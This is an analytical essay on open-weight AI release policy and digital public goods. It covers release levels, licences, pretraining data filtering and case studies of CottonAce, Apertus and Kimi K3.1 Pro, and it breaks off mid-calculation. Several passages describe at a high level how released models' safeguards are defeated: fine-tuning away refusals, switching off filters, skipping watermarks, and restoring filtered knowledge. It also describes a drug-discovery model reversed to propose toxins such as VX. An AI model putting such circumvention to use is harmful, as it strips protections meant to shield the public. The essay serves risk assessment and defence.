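Keeping a powerful model closed leaves its power with the company that made it. One expert interviewed by Stinckwich and colleagues feared that science was moving from public research into private laboratories, and that a few companies in rich countries would hold too much power. According to the study, training a large language model can cost $300–400 million. Most countries that can't get the weights therefore can't afford to build their own model.

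Users of a closed model have to rent it, and the owner can raise the price, change the model or cut off access. A ministry that sends the owner citizens' records loses control of them. Outsiders can test the model only as far as the owner allows. They can't retrain it to see what it might do if it no longer refused requests, so the public depends on the owner's account of the danger.

The owner also decides which places are worth serving. A Cambodian policymaker told the researchers that AI without the Khmer language would be useless there. Most clinical datasets come from a few rich settings, mainly in the United States and China, so diagnostic tools trained on them work less well where diseases and patients differ. A hospital with the weights could retrain the model on its own patients' data. But openness alone doesn't remove dependence. Another official warned that people who grow comfortable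 with an existing solution may stop developing their own skills, which could also happen with a free foreign model.

The OECD's *Benefits of AI openness*, a discussion paper for the G7, tries to measure some of the benefits. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the OECD found that open-weight models reach about 90% of the performance of closed models at launch, often at a much lower cost. It also found a statistically significant positive relationship across 33 countries between economic growth and open-source AI activity, measured by contributions on the software site GitHub.

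The second finding doesn't show that openness causes growth, since a growing economy can also afford more programmers. The first is more useful, but it supports both sides. If open models already do 90% as well, a ministry loses less by going without the newest one than it would if there were no open models. Existing open models reduce the added benefit of a release as well as its added harm. If another open model wrote the university's language almost as well, publishing would add only $30,000 of fraud a year, but schools would gain less than the full $400,000 because they could already use the other model.

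The OECD left risks for future research, so its paper can't show that the benefits exceed the harm. The G7 ministers, who relied on it, acknowledged "dual-use concerns" and also left the study of risks for later. Oddly, they said this future work would be about AI "that is not fully open", since publishing the training data alongside the weights would not stop anyone from misusing them.

### What people lose when nobody can undo a release

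Developers can't undo a harmful release, but if they withhold a model by mistake, they can publish it later, though some patients or pupils will have gone without it in the meantime. This difference justifies more caution than the expected harm alone would, provided developers learn something by waiting.

Suppose the university thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a dangerous ability it hasn't found, and that a year of testing would settle the question. If the model is safe, a year's delay loses the net gain of $160,000, so the expected cost of waiting is

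0.95 × $160,000 = $152,000

If the model is dangerous, publishing it causes a net loss of H dollars a year. The weights stay in use for ten years, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 × H, and waiting is better when H is more than about $300,000. If the university could recall the weights after the first year, the danger would last one year instead of ten, and waiting would be better only when H was more than about $3 million. In this example, being unable to recall the weights makes the annual loss that justifies waiting ten times smaller.

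By the same calculation, delay is pointless if the university has no test to run. It will know no more next year than it does now, and the delay will have cost $152,000. People who favour openness are right to be suspicious of a developer that keeps a model closed "until it is safe" without saying what evidence would lead it to release the model.

Neither sum accounts for fairness to the victims of fraud, who, unlike the schools, don't choose to use the model. The victims of a mass-casualty weapon could be anywhere, and a small developer could never compensate them. This is the best reason to set a limit for the most severe harms, even for someone who prefers to weigh benefits against harms in every other case.

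### Whether the DPGA should set a limit

The DPGA expects mostly small systems. Gimpel and Mirón Torres wrote that the DPGA focuses on smaller, task-specific, local models. When it launched its collection of digital public goods for AI in October 2026, it welcomed a shift towards "small, purpose-built, local and open AI". One could conclude that a severity limit would add work to address a danger that rarely arises.

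Small models can be dangerous, however. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that was tiny compared with a large chatbot. The researchers' company used it to design possible medicines, with a penalty for molecules that were likely to be toxic. When the researchers reversed the penalty, the model took less than six hours to produce 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made the molecules, which would have taken skill and controlled chemicals.

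A model for finding drugs against neglected diseases would fit the SDG on health very well. To recognise it, the DPGA would require the developer to publish the weights and all the training data, including any data on toxicity. The Standard would then reward openness that might do serious harm, and reviewers would have no rule for refusing recognition. The EU's computing threshold would not help, because the model would be far below it.

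The DPGA's own aims favour a limit on openness, based on what a system could do rather than its size. A product must meet all nine of the Standard's indicators, so openness isn't supposed to make up for harm. Under the UN's definition and the Global Digital Compact, digital public goods should also be safe as well as open. In a foreword to the United Nations University study, two directors of the Asian Development Bank, a DPGA member, warned that full openness could create risks of misuse and undermine the public interest.

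The DPGA could borrow California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and refuse any system that gives people a credible new way to cause such an incident. It would need a lower threshold for harms that affect fewer people, such as a model that identifies members of a persecuted minority from photographs. For these, a list of uses like the EU's would work better than a casualty count. The leaf classifier would pass both tests in minutes. The DPGA probably can't defend a specific number for ε, but it can require outside experts to explain in public why they consider a route to harm credible.

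The experts would be necessary because any quick screening produces mostly false alarms when dangerous systems are rare. Suppose one of 200 applications is truly dangerous, and a questionnaire catches 80% of dangerous systems but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The expected number of correct alarms is 0.8, and the expected number of false ones is about 10:

0.8 / (0.8 + 199 × 0.05) ≈ 0.07

Only about one in 13 systems flagged by the questionnaire should be refused, so automatically rejecting them all would exclude about twelve useful systems for each dangerous one. Experts could feasibly examine about eleven applications instead. The questionnaire would still miss one in five dangerous systems.

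Timing is a harder problem because applicants have to provide public links to what they have released, so the weights and data are normally public before the DPGA's reviewers see them. Refusing recognition at that point would keep ministries from mistaking the system for a safe one, but it would not undo the release. A developer with a drug-discovery model needs an answer before uploading anything, so the DPGA would have to publish its risk limit in advance and let developers ask for a confidential opinion.

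## Choosing the form of release and the safeguards

A developer whose model is too risky to publish in full can limit access or modify the model instead of withholding it entirely. The university could run its language model on a website, give the weights to a few approved teams, or remove some of the training data and retrain the model. Each option keeps some of the benefits of openness.

### Solaiman's levels of release

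In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted the ways of releasing generative AI into six levels. The examples show how each developer first released its system.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | All of it |
| Staged | More access over a planned period | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Can stop before the next stage |
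| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Midjourney | Can filter, monitor and withdraw the service |
| API | A connection for other people's programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 | The same, plus limits on each user |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B | Only over what it withholds |
| Fully open | Every component | EleutherAI's GPT-J | Almost none |

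Staged release is a schedule for moving between the other levels. OpenAI, for example, published four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest. Gating is also a separate choice, because a developer can require approval to use a website or to download the weights. The developer therefore has to decide what to release, to whom and when.

Two years later, in *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued that the debate neglected what people need after a release. People can use a released component only if they have enough computing power, the software is easy enough for them, and the model suits their purpose, for example by working in their language.

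Computing power alone can be a serious obstacle. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of a server. Through a hosted service, the same model cost $16 per million tokens of output, so $200,000 would buy 12.5 billion tokens. A small ministry might never need that many, in which case it would save money by using the service but would depend on the company running it.

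Easier access also helps people with bad intentions. Solaiman and colleagues mention simple apps that people, including minors, have used to make sexual images of others without their consent. High costs deter some misuse, but they would stop a rural school long before a well-funded criminal group.

### What each form of release allows

The table uses the four purposes of openness described earlier: running, auditing, adapting and reproducing a model. The last column applies the current DPG Standard, including its open data rule.

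| Form of release | Purposes that survive | Control the developer keeps | Can it be a DPG? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Running; limited auditing; adapting if the developer offers fine-tuning | Filters, monitoring, withdrawal | No |
| Gated access to weights | Running, adapting and testing behaviour, for approved people | Choice of people, but little control over their copies | No |
| Staged release | Depends on the stage | Can stop before the next stage | Only after a final stage of full release |
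| Weights without data | Running, adapting and testing behaviour | Only over the data | No |
| Full release | All four, given enough computing power | Almost none | Yes, if it meets the other indicators |

Outsiders can audit a hosted model more thoroughly than one might expect. For example, some worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by running standard tests through the API. But testing through a website can also mislead an auditor, who may not know whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. This matters if the developer later publishes the weights without the filter.

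Gating works poorly for weights that people can download. Solaiman points out that researchers share files and passwords within their own circles. If the university approved 200 people and each had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Restricting the weights to approved people would be pointless under an open licence, because the first approved person could lawfully republish them. It is safer to let approved people work with the model on the university's computers.

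Staged release is useful if the developer learns something at each stage. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) suggests starting with trusted partners, then giving access to more researchers and finally to the public, as evidence of safety accumulates. The report came out of a workshop held by GitHub and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups.

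However, waiting for trusted partners to run into a problem is a weak test. If one user in 1,000 would discover a dangerous use, 50 partners have only about a 5% chance of finding it (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The partners also have no wish to commit fraud, so they are less likely to discover how the model could help with it. The university should ask some of them to attack the model, and decide beforehand which results would stop the release. It also needs to protect the weights in the meantime. Stability AI had planned to offer Stable Diffusion, its image generator, through a hosted service first, but someone leaked the weights after 12 days.

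Srikumar and colleagues also suggest releasing some components, such as the architecture and training data, instead of the weights. This lets researchers look for bias in a large model that few people could afford to train. Withholding the weights gives little protection against misuse of a small model, like the one that generated designs for nerve agents, because anyone with the data could train it again cheaply. If the data is harmless, though, the developer could apply to have the dataset alone recognised as a DPG.

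### Safeguards that travel with the weights

A downloaded model runs without the safeguards on the developer's servers, such as limits on the number of requests, user accounts, monitoring, and filters that check requests and answers.

Other safeguards come with the download, but users can remove them. Stable Diffusion had a filter that mainly blocked sexual images and let violent ones through, and anyone running the model privately could switch it off. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI output, have a similar weakness. Srikumar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody could build a watermark into a language model's weights. The program running the model had to add it, so users could leave that step out.

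A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in its weights, but fine-tuning can remove it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards against tampering within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Encrypting the weights would keep out people without a key, but a model that needs its owner's key is not open.

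Gaps in a model's knowledge also remain after its release, and they are harder to undo than refusals. That is the reason to remove dangerous material before training.

### How use-restricting licences work

A licence also applies to copies of the weights, at least formally. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) prohibit using a model for listed purposes. The OpenRAIL variety allows any other use, including commercial use, and lets people change and share the model if they pass on the same restrictions. If the cassava institute forbade insurers to set premiums with its classifier, the banana growers would have to include that restriction when they published their own version.

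*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compared seven such licences and found 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all forbade discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Some restrictions have exceptions. One forbids medical advice from an unaccredited system, unless a medical professional oversees it or the use is internal research with independent oversight.

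McDuff and colleagues argue that legislation is slow and general, while developers know the weaknesses of their own models. A translation program that makes many mistakes may be fine for holiday messages but dangerous for prescriptions. Large companies can write contracts for such cases, but a small research team often can't. Without a ready-made licence, the team may have to choose between releasing the model without restrictions and not releasing it.

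### Why the community of practice rejected them

The Digital Public Goods Alliance's community of practice had a similar reason to consider RAIL. Its 2023 discussion paper distinguished between harm caused by how developers build a system, such as bias in the training data, and harm caused by how people use it. Responsible development can reduce the first kind, but open-source developers have little influence over the second, since most don't know who uses their work and don't consider themselves liable. A list of forbidden uses seemed to address this second kind of harm, and it suited a standard that requires products to do no harm.

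By August 2024, the group had decided against recommending these licences. Gimpel reports three objections.

One objection was that restricting what a model may be used for contradicts the freedom to use open-source work for any purpose. Such restrictions also affect harmless users. Read literally, a clause against breaking any national law would forbid a newspaper from using the model to criticize the government in a country that bans such criticism. A ministry would also have to check every new use against the list of prohibited uses, although a DPG is meant to be usable without asking permission.

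The group also doubted that anyone could enforce the licences. Solaiman had noted that the model's owner has to pursue violations, lawsuits are slow and expensive, and nobody can fully monitor a downloaded model. If the cassava institute had a 1% chance of catching an insurer and winning $200,000, the insurer's expected penalty would be $2,000. The insurer would gain by breaking the licence if the classifier saved it more than that. A large insurer's lawyers might still forbid this, so the licence would have some effect on companies that take contracts seriously, but hardly any on a fraudster, who is already breaking the law.

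The third objection was that the licence could create a false sense of security, because developers might treat it as a substitute for testing and other precautions. The group concluded that restricting a public good while adding little to safety would work against the Standard's aims.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the licences largely agree that they are hard to enforce. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, call the tools for detecting violations "severely lacking". They call for better ones, such as public channels for complaints, "fingerprints" that identify a copied model, and watermarks that identify its output. They present the licences as optional for developers.

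Their online generator produced 308 such licences in 14 months, which shows that many developers want them. But users were least likely to choose the optional clauses on activities that risk death or injury, probably because they didn't expect text models to cause either. The resulting licences may therefore be less likely to cover the most serious harms.

The adoption figures are also less favourable than the authors suggest. RAIL licences covered 24% of the licensed models on Hugging Face in January 2024, but 12.1% in the 2025 study. The number of models under RAIL licences probably rose from 41,700 to nearly 80,000, but other licences grew faster. Some developers have changed their minds. DeepSeek restricted use of its V3 model but published R1 under the MIT licence, and Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL licence to an open-source one and back.

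Support for the licences continues outside the DPGA. *Advancing Open Source AI in India* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a report for Germany's development agency and the Indian industry body Nasscom, recommends permissive licences for wide adoption and OpenRAIL or similar terms where a model needs extra safeguards. It combines these terms with technical protection, which partly answers the worry about false security. Its co-author Urvashi Aneja and Alek Tarkowski, a co-author of the 2024 paper by McDuff and colleagues, both belonged to the DPGA's community of practice, so the decision against RAIL may not have been unanimous.

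The DPGA was right not to accept these licences. Better detection would answer the objection about enforcement but not the one about free use. None of these studies shows that a licence has prevented serious harm. A developer who isn't seeking DPG status could still reasonably use such a licence to discourage misuse by established companies, but shouldn't count on it to reduce the risk from criminals.

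### Removing dangerous material before training

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested whether a model can keep a safeguard after its weights become public. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary web text and others on text without material related to biological weapons.

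Their filter first approved every document with fewer than two words from a list of terms such as "pathogen", which cleared more than 90% of the documents. A small AI model then read the rest and decided which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the AI model and removed every document with two or more listed words, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase.

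The researchers tested the filtered models on a public test of biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and also ran a version in which the model couldn't compare the answers. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary model on general knowledge and common sense.

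The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The models still resisted, and the researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid the rival method, which scrambles how a finished model handles dangerous topics. This matters for DPGs because ministries will fine-tune them for ordinary reasons.

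Ten thousand steps is not much of an obstacle in itself, because the attack took about 17 hours on two processors and an attacker could easily continue for longer. The paper suggests that good training text would be harder to get. The dataset it used, including the tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering has other limits. The filtered models could use a relevant scientific abstract when the researchers put one in the question, so a model with a search engine may be able to look up much of what filtering kept it from learning. Adding the rival method helped, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The models were also weak for their size, and the test measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

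Filtering also seems to work for specialised facts but not for general behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. The university couldn't filter out fraud, because a model that can write a convincing letter from a clinic can also write one from a bank. The drug-discovery model has a different problem, because it needs toxicity data to avoid suggesting poisonous medicines. Hacking is a more plausible target for filtering, because a model for schools or clinics has little use for instructions on it.

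### Publishing the filtered data

Filtering fits the DPGA's open data rule better than most safeguards. The rule covers the data a developer used, so the developer can publish the filtered dataset and keep the removed documents private. Publishing the removed documents as well would give an attacker the text needed to undo the filtering.

The danger of the removed file depends on how accurate the filter is. Let b be the share of dangerous documents in the original collection, c the share of these that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless documents that it removes by mistake. The share of dangerous documents in the removed file is then

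cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

Suppose one document in 1,000 in a collection is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones. If the filter also removes 8% of the harmless documents, about one in 85 of the removed documents is dangerous. If it removes only 0.1% of the harmless documents, almost half of the removed documents are dangerous. A more precise filter therefore does less damage to the training data, but the file of documents it removes is more useful to attackers.

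O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed as a precaution. But they published the filtering code, and the documents came from a public collection of web text, so someone could probably recreate much of the removed set. A DPG would have the same weakness, because the Standard requires open code for processing data. If the original documents are already online, the only added harm comes from saving someone the effort of sorting them. If they come from a laboratory's private records, nobody outside the laboratory can repeat the filtering.

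The rule on test data is a bigger problem. To check that a filter has worked, a developer needs to test the model with questions about the dangerous subject. The public biology test is harmless enough to share, but a more realistic one might not be. As with the children's recordings, the developer might have to either publish the realistic test or not use it, unless the DPGA allowed extra tests on private data.

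If the removed documents are kept secret, outsiders also can't tell how much useful material was lost. For example, a filter that searches for the word "pathogen" could remove advice on preventing cholera. The developer could publish the criteria and the number of documents removed on each subject, and let an independent auditor search the removed documents. The DPGA could ask for this without relaxing its rule, because the removed documents are not training data.

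### Testing and the duties of others

Developers of open models have good reason to test more thoroughly than developers of closed ones, because they can fix less after release. Srikumar and colleagues recommend testing whether people could get around the safeguards once the model is released, including by fine-tuning it to behave as badly as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They also recommend giving outside testers controlled access. Given the findings of *Deep Ignorance*, it also makes sense to test the model with access to a search engine.

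A responsible-use guide describes what a model is for, where it fails and how people who build on it can reduce the risk of misuse. In its guide, the cassava institute could advise an agricultural agency to test the classifier on local varieties before distributing an app. Developers can also supply tools, such as Meta's Llama Guard, a separate model that helps app developers filter risky output. Neither a guide nor a tool restrains someone who wants to do harm.

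Because the original developer loses control of an open model, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) spreads responsibility for such models across several groups. Srikumar and colleagues describe these groups' duties in more detail. The last column of the table applies the duties to the university's language model.

| Group | Main duties | Example |
|---|---|---|
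| Developer | Screen the training data, test for misuse, write guidance | Measure how convincing the model's fake bank messages are |
| Host, such as Hugging Face | Handle complaints and moderate the models on its site | Remove a version that someone advertises for fraud |
| Adapter, who fine-tunes the model | Test the new version and add safeguards for its purpose | Check that a version for clinics doesn't invent doses |
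| App developer | Filter output, tell users that AI produced it, respond to misuse | Block requests to write in a bank's name |

Hosts are in a good position to act because many people find models through them. But checking every model before it goes online would slow down projects that change often, and could make a host look more like a publisher than a neutral platform. A host that also runs the models can monitor use much as an app developer does, but one that only stores files can't see what people do with their copies.

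These duties work best against carelessness. Honest adapters may read the guide and run the tests, but adapters also include fraudsters who fine-tune the model at home and will ignore both. Checks can also be missed if each group assumes that another has done them. The DPG Standard does little to prevent this, because the Digital Public Goods Alliance examines only the design of the core product, so its review mainly covers the first row of the table.

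### An order of choices

The developer should choose the least restrictive option that brings the added risk under its limit. Since the DPGA sets no limit, the developer has to state its own. It can then go through these options in order and stop at the first that is safe enough:

1. Publish everything. This suits the leaf classifier and most other narrow tools. The choice has failed if people report serious harm that the risk assessment missed.
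2. Filter the data, retrain the model and publish the result. This suits dangers that depend on specialised knowledge the model doesn't need for its purpose. It has failed if outsiders can restore that knowledge with text that is cheap and easy to find.
3. Publish everything later or in stages. This suits dangers that defenders can deal with by a known date, as when banks need six months to improve their filters. It has failed if the weights leak, or if the date arrives and the banks have done nothing.
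4. Publish the weights and code but not the data. This helps only if the data is the source of the danger. It has failed if the model reproduces private records.
5. Host the model and publish the components that are safe to share. It has failed if others can cheaply rebuild the weights from those components, or if misusers regularly get past the monitoring.
6. Let approved people use the model on the developer's computers. It has failed if someone copies the weights, or if the developer admits only friendly auditors.
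7. Keep the model closed. This has failed if the weights leak. It is no longer justified if an equally capable open model has appeared, or if the developer has no test planned that could change its mind.

Only the first three can lead to recognition as a DPG. A use-restricting licence isn't on the list because it doesn't change what a determined criminal can do.

The developer can still switch to a more restrictive option while it alone holds the weights. After publication, it can only limit the damage, by warning users, asking hosts to remove the files, publishing a safer version and helping defenders. It should therefore decide before release who will watch for these signs and whom they will tell.

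## Three AI systems taken through the whole procedure

The Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) has recognised three AI systems, but it is unclear which ones. The first case is therefore CottonAce, an Indian app that counts pests in cotton fields, whose developer has published the photographs used to build it. The other two are Apertus, a public language model from Switzerland, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger one from China. None of the verdicts is a DPGA ruling.

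The same limit on harm applies to all three systems. It rules out a release that gives people a credible new way to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. The 50-person threshold comes from California.

### CottonAce

The pink bollworm is a moth whose caterpillars eat cotton from inside the boll, where sprays hardly reach them. Farmers therefore have to spray earlier, and they decide when by counting the adult moths caught in pheromone traps. The Indian non-profit Wadhwani AI built an app, CottonAce, to do the counting. According to Wadhwani AI's *Pest Management for Cotton Farming*, a "lead farmer" or agricultural adviser photographs the catch, the model identifies and counts the pests, and the app converts the count into an infestation level and advice. The lead farmer passes this on to neighbours, who don't need a phone. The app works offline and in nine languages,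 and Wadhwani AI reports that over 6,000 farmers in ten Indian states used it between June and December 2021.

Suppose a ministry of agriculture in another cotton-growing country wants its own version. The ministry needs to run the model offline, adapt it to local pests and find out how often it miscounts.

The ministry can get the photographs from Wadhwani AI's *pest-management-opendata*, which is on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence. Thousands of small farmers and advisers took them over five years. Some were taken for an organised collection and others during ordinary use of the app, which Wadhwani AI describes as less controlled. The messier photographs are valuable because they resemble those the model will receive in the field. The dataset page lists a loading program instead of image files, so the ministry should run it to check that the photographs still download.

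The same page lists no weights or training code. The phone app works without a connection, so it must contain the weights. A skilled programmer might be able to extract them, but that wouldn't give the ministry permission to use them. Unless Wadhwani AI has published the model elsewhere under an open licence, the ministry has only the data.

Most developers instead publish the weights and keep the data private. None of the labelling schemes has a label for a release like CottonAce's. The Model Openness Framework has no class for a release without weights, and the Open Source Initiative's definition and all four of the G7's labels require them. The ministry may still be better off than with the weights alone, because it could train a standard object-detection model on the photographs, which would cost far less than spending five years collecting them.

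Wadhwani AI says organisations can deploy CottonAce "as a digital public good", but this is the developer's own description. Under the DPG Standard, the link to the Sustainable Development Goals is easy to show and the missing weights and code are disqualifying. The other gaps are smaller:

- Apache 2.0 allows people to use, change and share the photographs for any purpose, but its authors wrote it for software. A reviewer might ask for an open-data licence.
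- The README on the dataset page is about one kilobyte long, or fewer than 200 words. That is too short for the data documentation that the DPGA requires, although Wadhwani AI's paper on the dataset could supply much of it.
- Wadhwani AI advertises that the system prevented 70% of crop loss. A model card would also need the error in the counts, because crop losses depend on the weather, the spraying and the advice as well.
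- Farmers' photographs can include faces, and phones often record where a picture was taken. Someone has to check that the published files contain neither.

Serious misuse of a program that counts moths is hard to imagine, and mistakes are more likely to do harm. Suppose the app recommends spraying at eight moths, a trap contains ten, and the model misses 30% of them. The app reports seven, and the farmer doesn't spray. If the farmer tells 20 neighbours, one bad photograph affects 21 farms. But this can happen whether or not the weights are public, and publishing them would help outsiders find the error. Release therefore adds almost no harm and may reduce it. CottonAce is far below the limit, so the right form of release is to publish everything.

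Based on the components that Wadhwani AI has put on the dataset page, CottonAce is not eligible as an AI system. It would probably qualify if Wadhwani AI published the weights and code under an open-source licence and completed the documentation.

In the meantime, Wadhwani AI could apply with the dataset alone, or with the app's code as ordinary software. The Ersilia Model Hub is a precedent for software that distributes AI. MESA's *Ersilia Model Hub* (2021) describes it as a free repository of AI models for finding drugs against neglected diseases. The certificate in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Ersilia Model Hub* (2024) classifies it as open software, and according to the registry entry, the Alliance reviewed only the repositories that the applicant submitted. The hub's recognition therefore does not show that each model in it meets the requirements for AI systems, including the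 one on training data. A ministry that finds an AI product in the registry should check its category first.

### Apertus

EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, released Apertus in September 2025 together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It is a large language model that comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights. heise's *Apertus* reports that the developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Around 40% of the text is not in English, including some in Swiss German and Romansh, which few models cover well. A later version would need its own inventory, since the developers could change the data or the terms.

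Few language models of this size have been released as completely. The developers published the architecture, weights, intermediate weights, training data and detailed documentation. swiss.tech's *Switzerland launches its first open and transparent AI model* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. A reviewer would still have to check that no acceptable-use policy on the download page adds conditions.

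Permission and documents are therefore no obstacle to any of the four purposes of openness. The cost of computing is. At two bytes per weight, the small model takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good graphics card at home. The large one takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, or about $50,000 at the price of $25,000 per processor given earlier for Llama 3.1. Reproducing it is another matter. The training ran for three months on more than 4,000 processors:

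4,000 × 90 days × 24 hours ≈ 8.6 million processor-hours

Repeating the training would cost about $16 million at the rate Kapoor and colleagues used for Llama 2, and newer processors are more expensive to rent. Hardly anyone will do it, but people can still search the data or compare the intermediate weights to see when the model learned something.

Apertus probably belongs in Class I of the Model Openness Framework, which accepts datasets under any licence. It should also meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, and it seems to fit the G7's top label, "Open Source AI with Open Data".

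#### Whether public web pages count as open data

According to swiss.tech, the developers used only publicly available sources, respected opt-outs and removed personal data. Website owners usually opt out with a text file listing the pages that crawlers should not visit. The developers applied these opt-outs retroactively, according to their technical report. For example, if a newspaper had only recently begun to refuse crawlers, they removed its articles from copies of the web that others had made years before. This is more considerate than the usual practice of checking only when the crawler visits, but it can't help an owner who opts out after training, because the weights are already public.

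An opt-out is still different from an open licence. Suppose that of 100 web pages, six carry an opt-out, ten have an open licence and 84 have neither. Apertus's developers could train on 94 of them. Under a strict reading of the DPG Standard, they could use only the ten openly licensed pages.

A more generous reviewer might check only the licence on each dataset. Much of the text in Apertus comes from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, filtered collections of web pages that Hugging Face publishes under the Open Data Commons Attribution Licence. That licence conforms to the Open Definition, which is what the DPGA asks of a dataset, so the reviewer could accept both. But the licence covers the rights in the database as a collection and explicitly excludes any rights in the individual pages, which Hugging Face doesn't own and couldn't have licensed.

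The strict reading is more likely. It fits the requirement as Mirón Torres worded it, and the generous reading would let anyone turn other people's copyrighted work into open data by compiling it. But the DPGA hasn't said which reading it would use for a web collection, and the choice affects almost every large language model whose developers might apply.

The governed access that Stinckwich and colleagues proposed for sensitive data wouldn't help Apertus, because the pages it was trained on are mostly not sensitive and anyone can already read them. The obstacle is that their owners haven't licensed them. If the DPGA wants Apertus to qualify, it needs a separate rule for public data, perhaps like the Open Source Initiative's. The review that Gimpel and Mirón Torres described wouldn't cover this case if it were limited to sensitive data.

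Because the data rule appears to cover base models, developers who fine-tune Apertus on openly licensed data would have the same problem.

#### The added harm

The developers say that Apertus performs about as well as Meta's Llama 3, whose weights were available more than a year earlier. Apertus therefore added very little to most kinds of misuse even when it was new, and by late 2026 there were far more capable open models. The most likely exception is misuse in small languages. Like the university's model in the earlier example, Apertus could help a fraudster write convincing messages in Romansh. But Romansh has only some tens of thousands of speakers, and almost all of them also speak German or another larger language in which fraudsters already have good tools.

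The amount of computation used in training gives the same impression:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

This is 63% of the European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Training on about 24 trillion tokens would have crossed the threshold without necessarily making the model dangerous, so this percentage is weaker evidence than the comparison with Llama 3.

Personal data is the more realistic danger. If the web pages contained ten million private phone numbers and the filter caught 99% of them, 100,000 would remain. To limit memorisation, the developers also left a small share of the tokens out of the training error. The model gets no direct practice at predicting those tokens, which makes it harder for it to learn a long passage word for word. This does not protect the published data, which may still contain pages that their owners have since deleted.

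None of this comes near the limit, and full publication was the right form of release.

Apertus is open-source AI with acceptable risk, but it is probably not eligible as a digital public good because of the Standard's rule on data licences. With a suitable risk assessment, it would probably pass if the DPGA accepted the licence on the collection of training texts, or if the developers retrained the model only on openly licensed text.

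### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, Chinese time. The model was available immediately through Moonshot's apps and API, and the company published the weights on 4 November. A ministry might want to run it on its own computers, to write and check software without sending confidential code abroad.

Maier (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot used much more of this training than before, across hundreds of types of task.

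Moonshot had released Kimi K3's weights, a technical report and some of the software it uses to run models and AI agents on many processors, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. That list doesn't include the training data or the complete training code. The company promised the weights for K3.1 Pro. Outsiders can therefore run and adapt the model, but they can't reproduce it or search its training data.

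Running it is expensive too. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so a model of the same size needs at least 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. At $25,000 each, the processors would cost $500,000, excluding servers, which is ten times as much as for the large Apertus model.

Moonshot's licences have become more restrictive. When it released Kimi K2 in July 2025, the company added a clause to the MIT licence requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3. 0dev's *Moonshot AI Releases Open Weights for 2.8 Trillion Parameter Kimi-K3 Model* reports that this licence requires large commercial users to sign separate agreements. 0dev is an anonymous site, so its report is worth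 checking against the licence itself.

If K3.1 Pro has the same terms, its label is Weights Available AI, the lowest of the G7's four. It gets no class under the Model Openness Framework and doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. A small ministry would probably never notice the restriction, but it would be enough to prevent the model's recognition as a digital public good, as would the missing data or the missing code alone.

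#### What the removal of hacking material achieved

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced its new Kimi model's capacity for cyberattacks by removing material about them from the training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model scored 33%.

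The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. This sounds better than it is. If an attacker could try each task twice and the attempts were independent, the filtered model would succeed in

1 − 0.19² ≈ 96%

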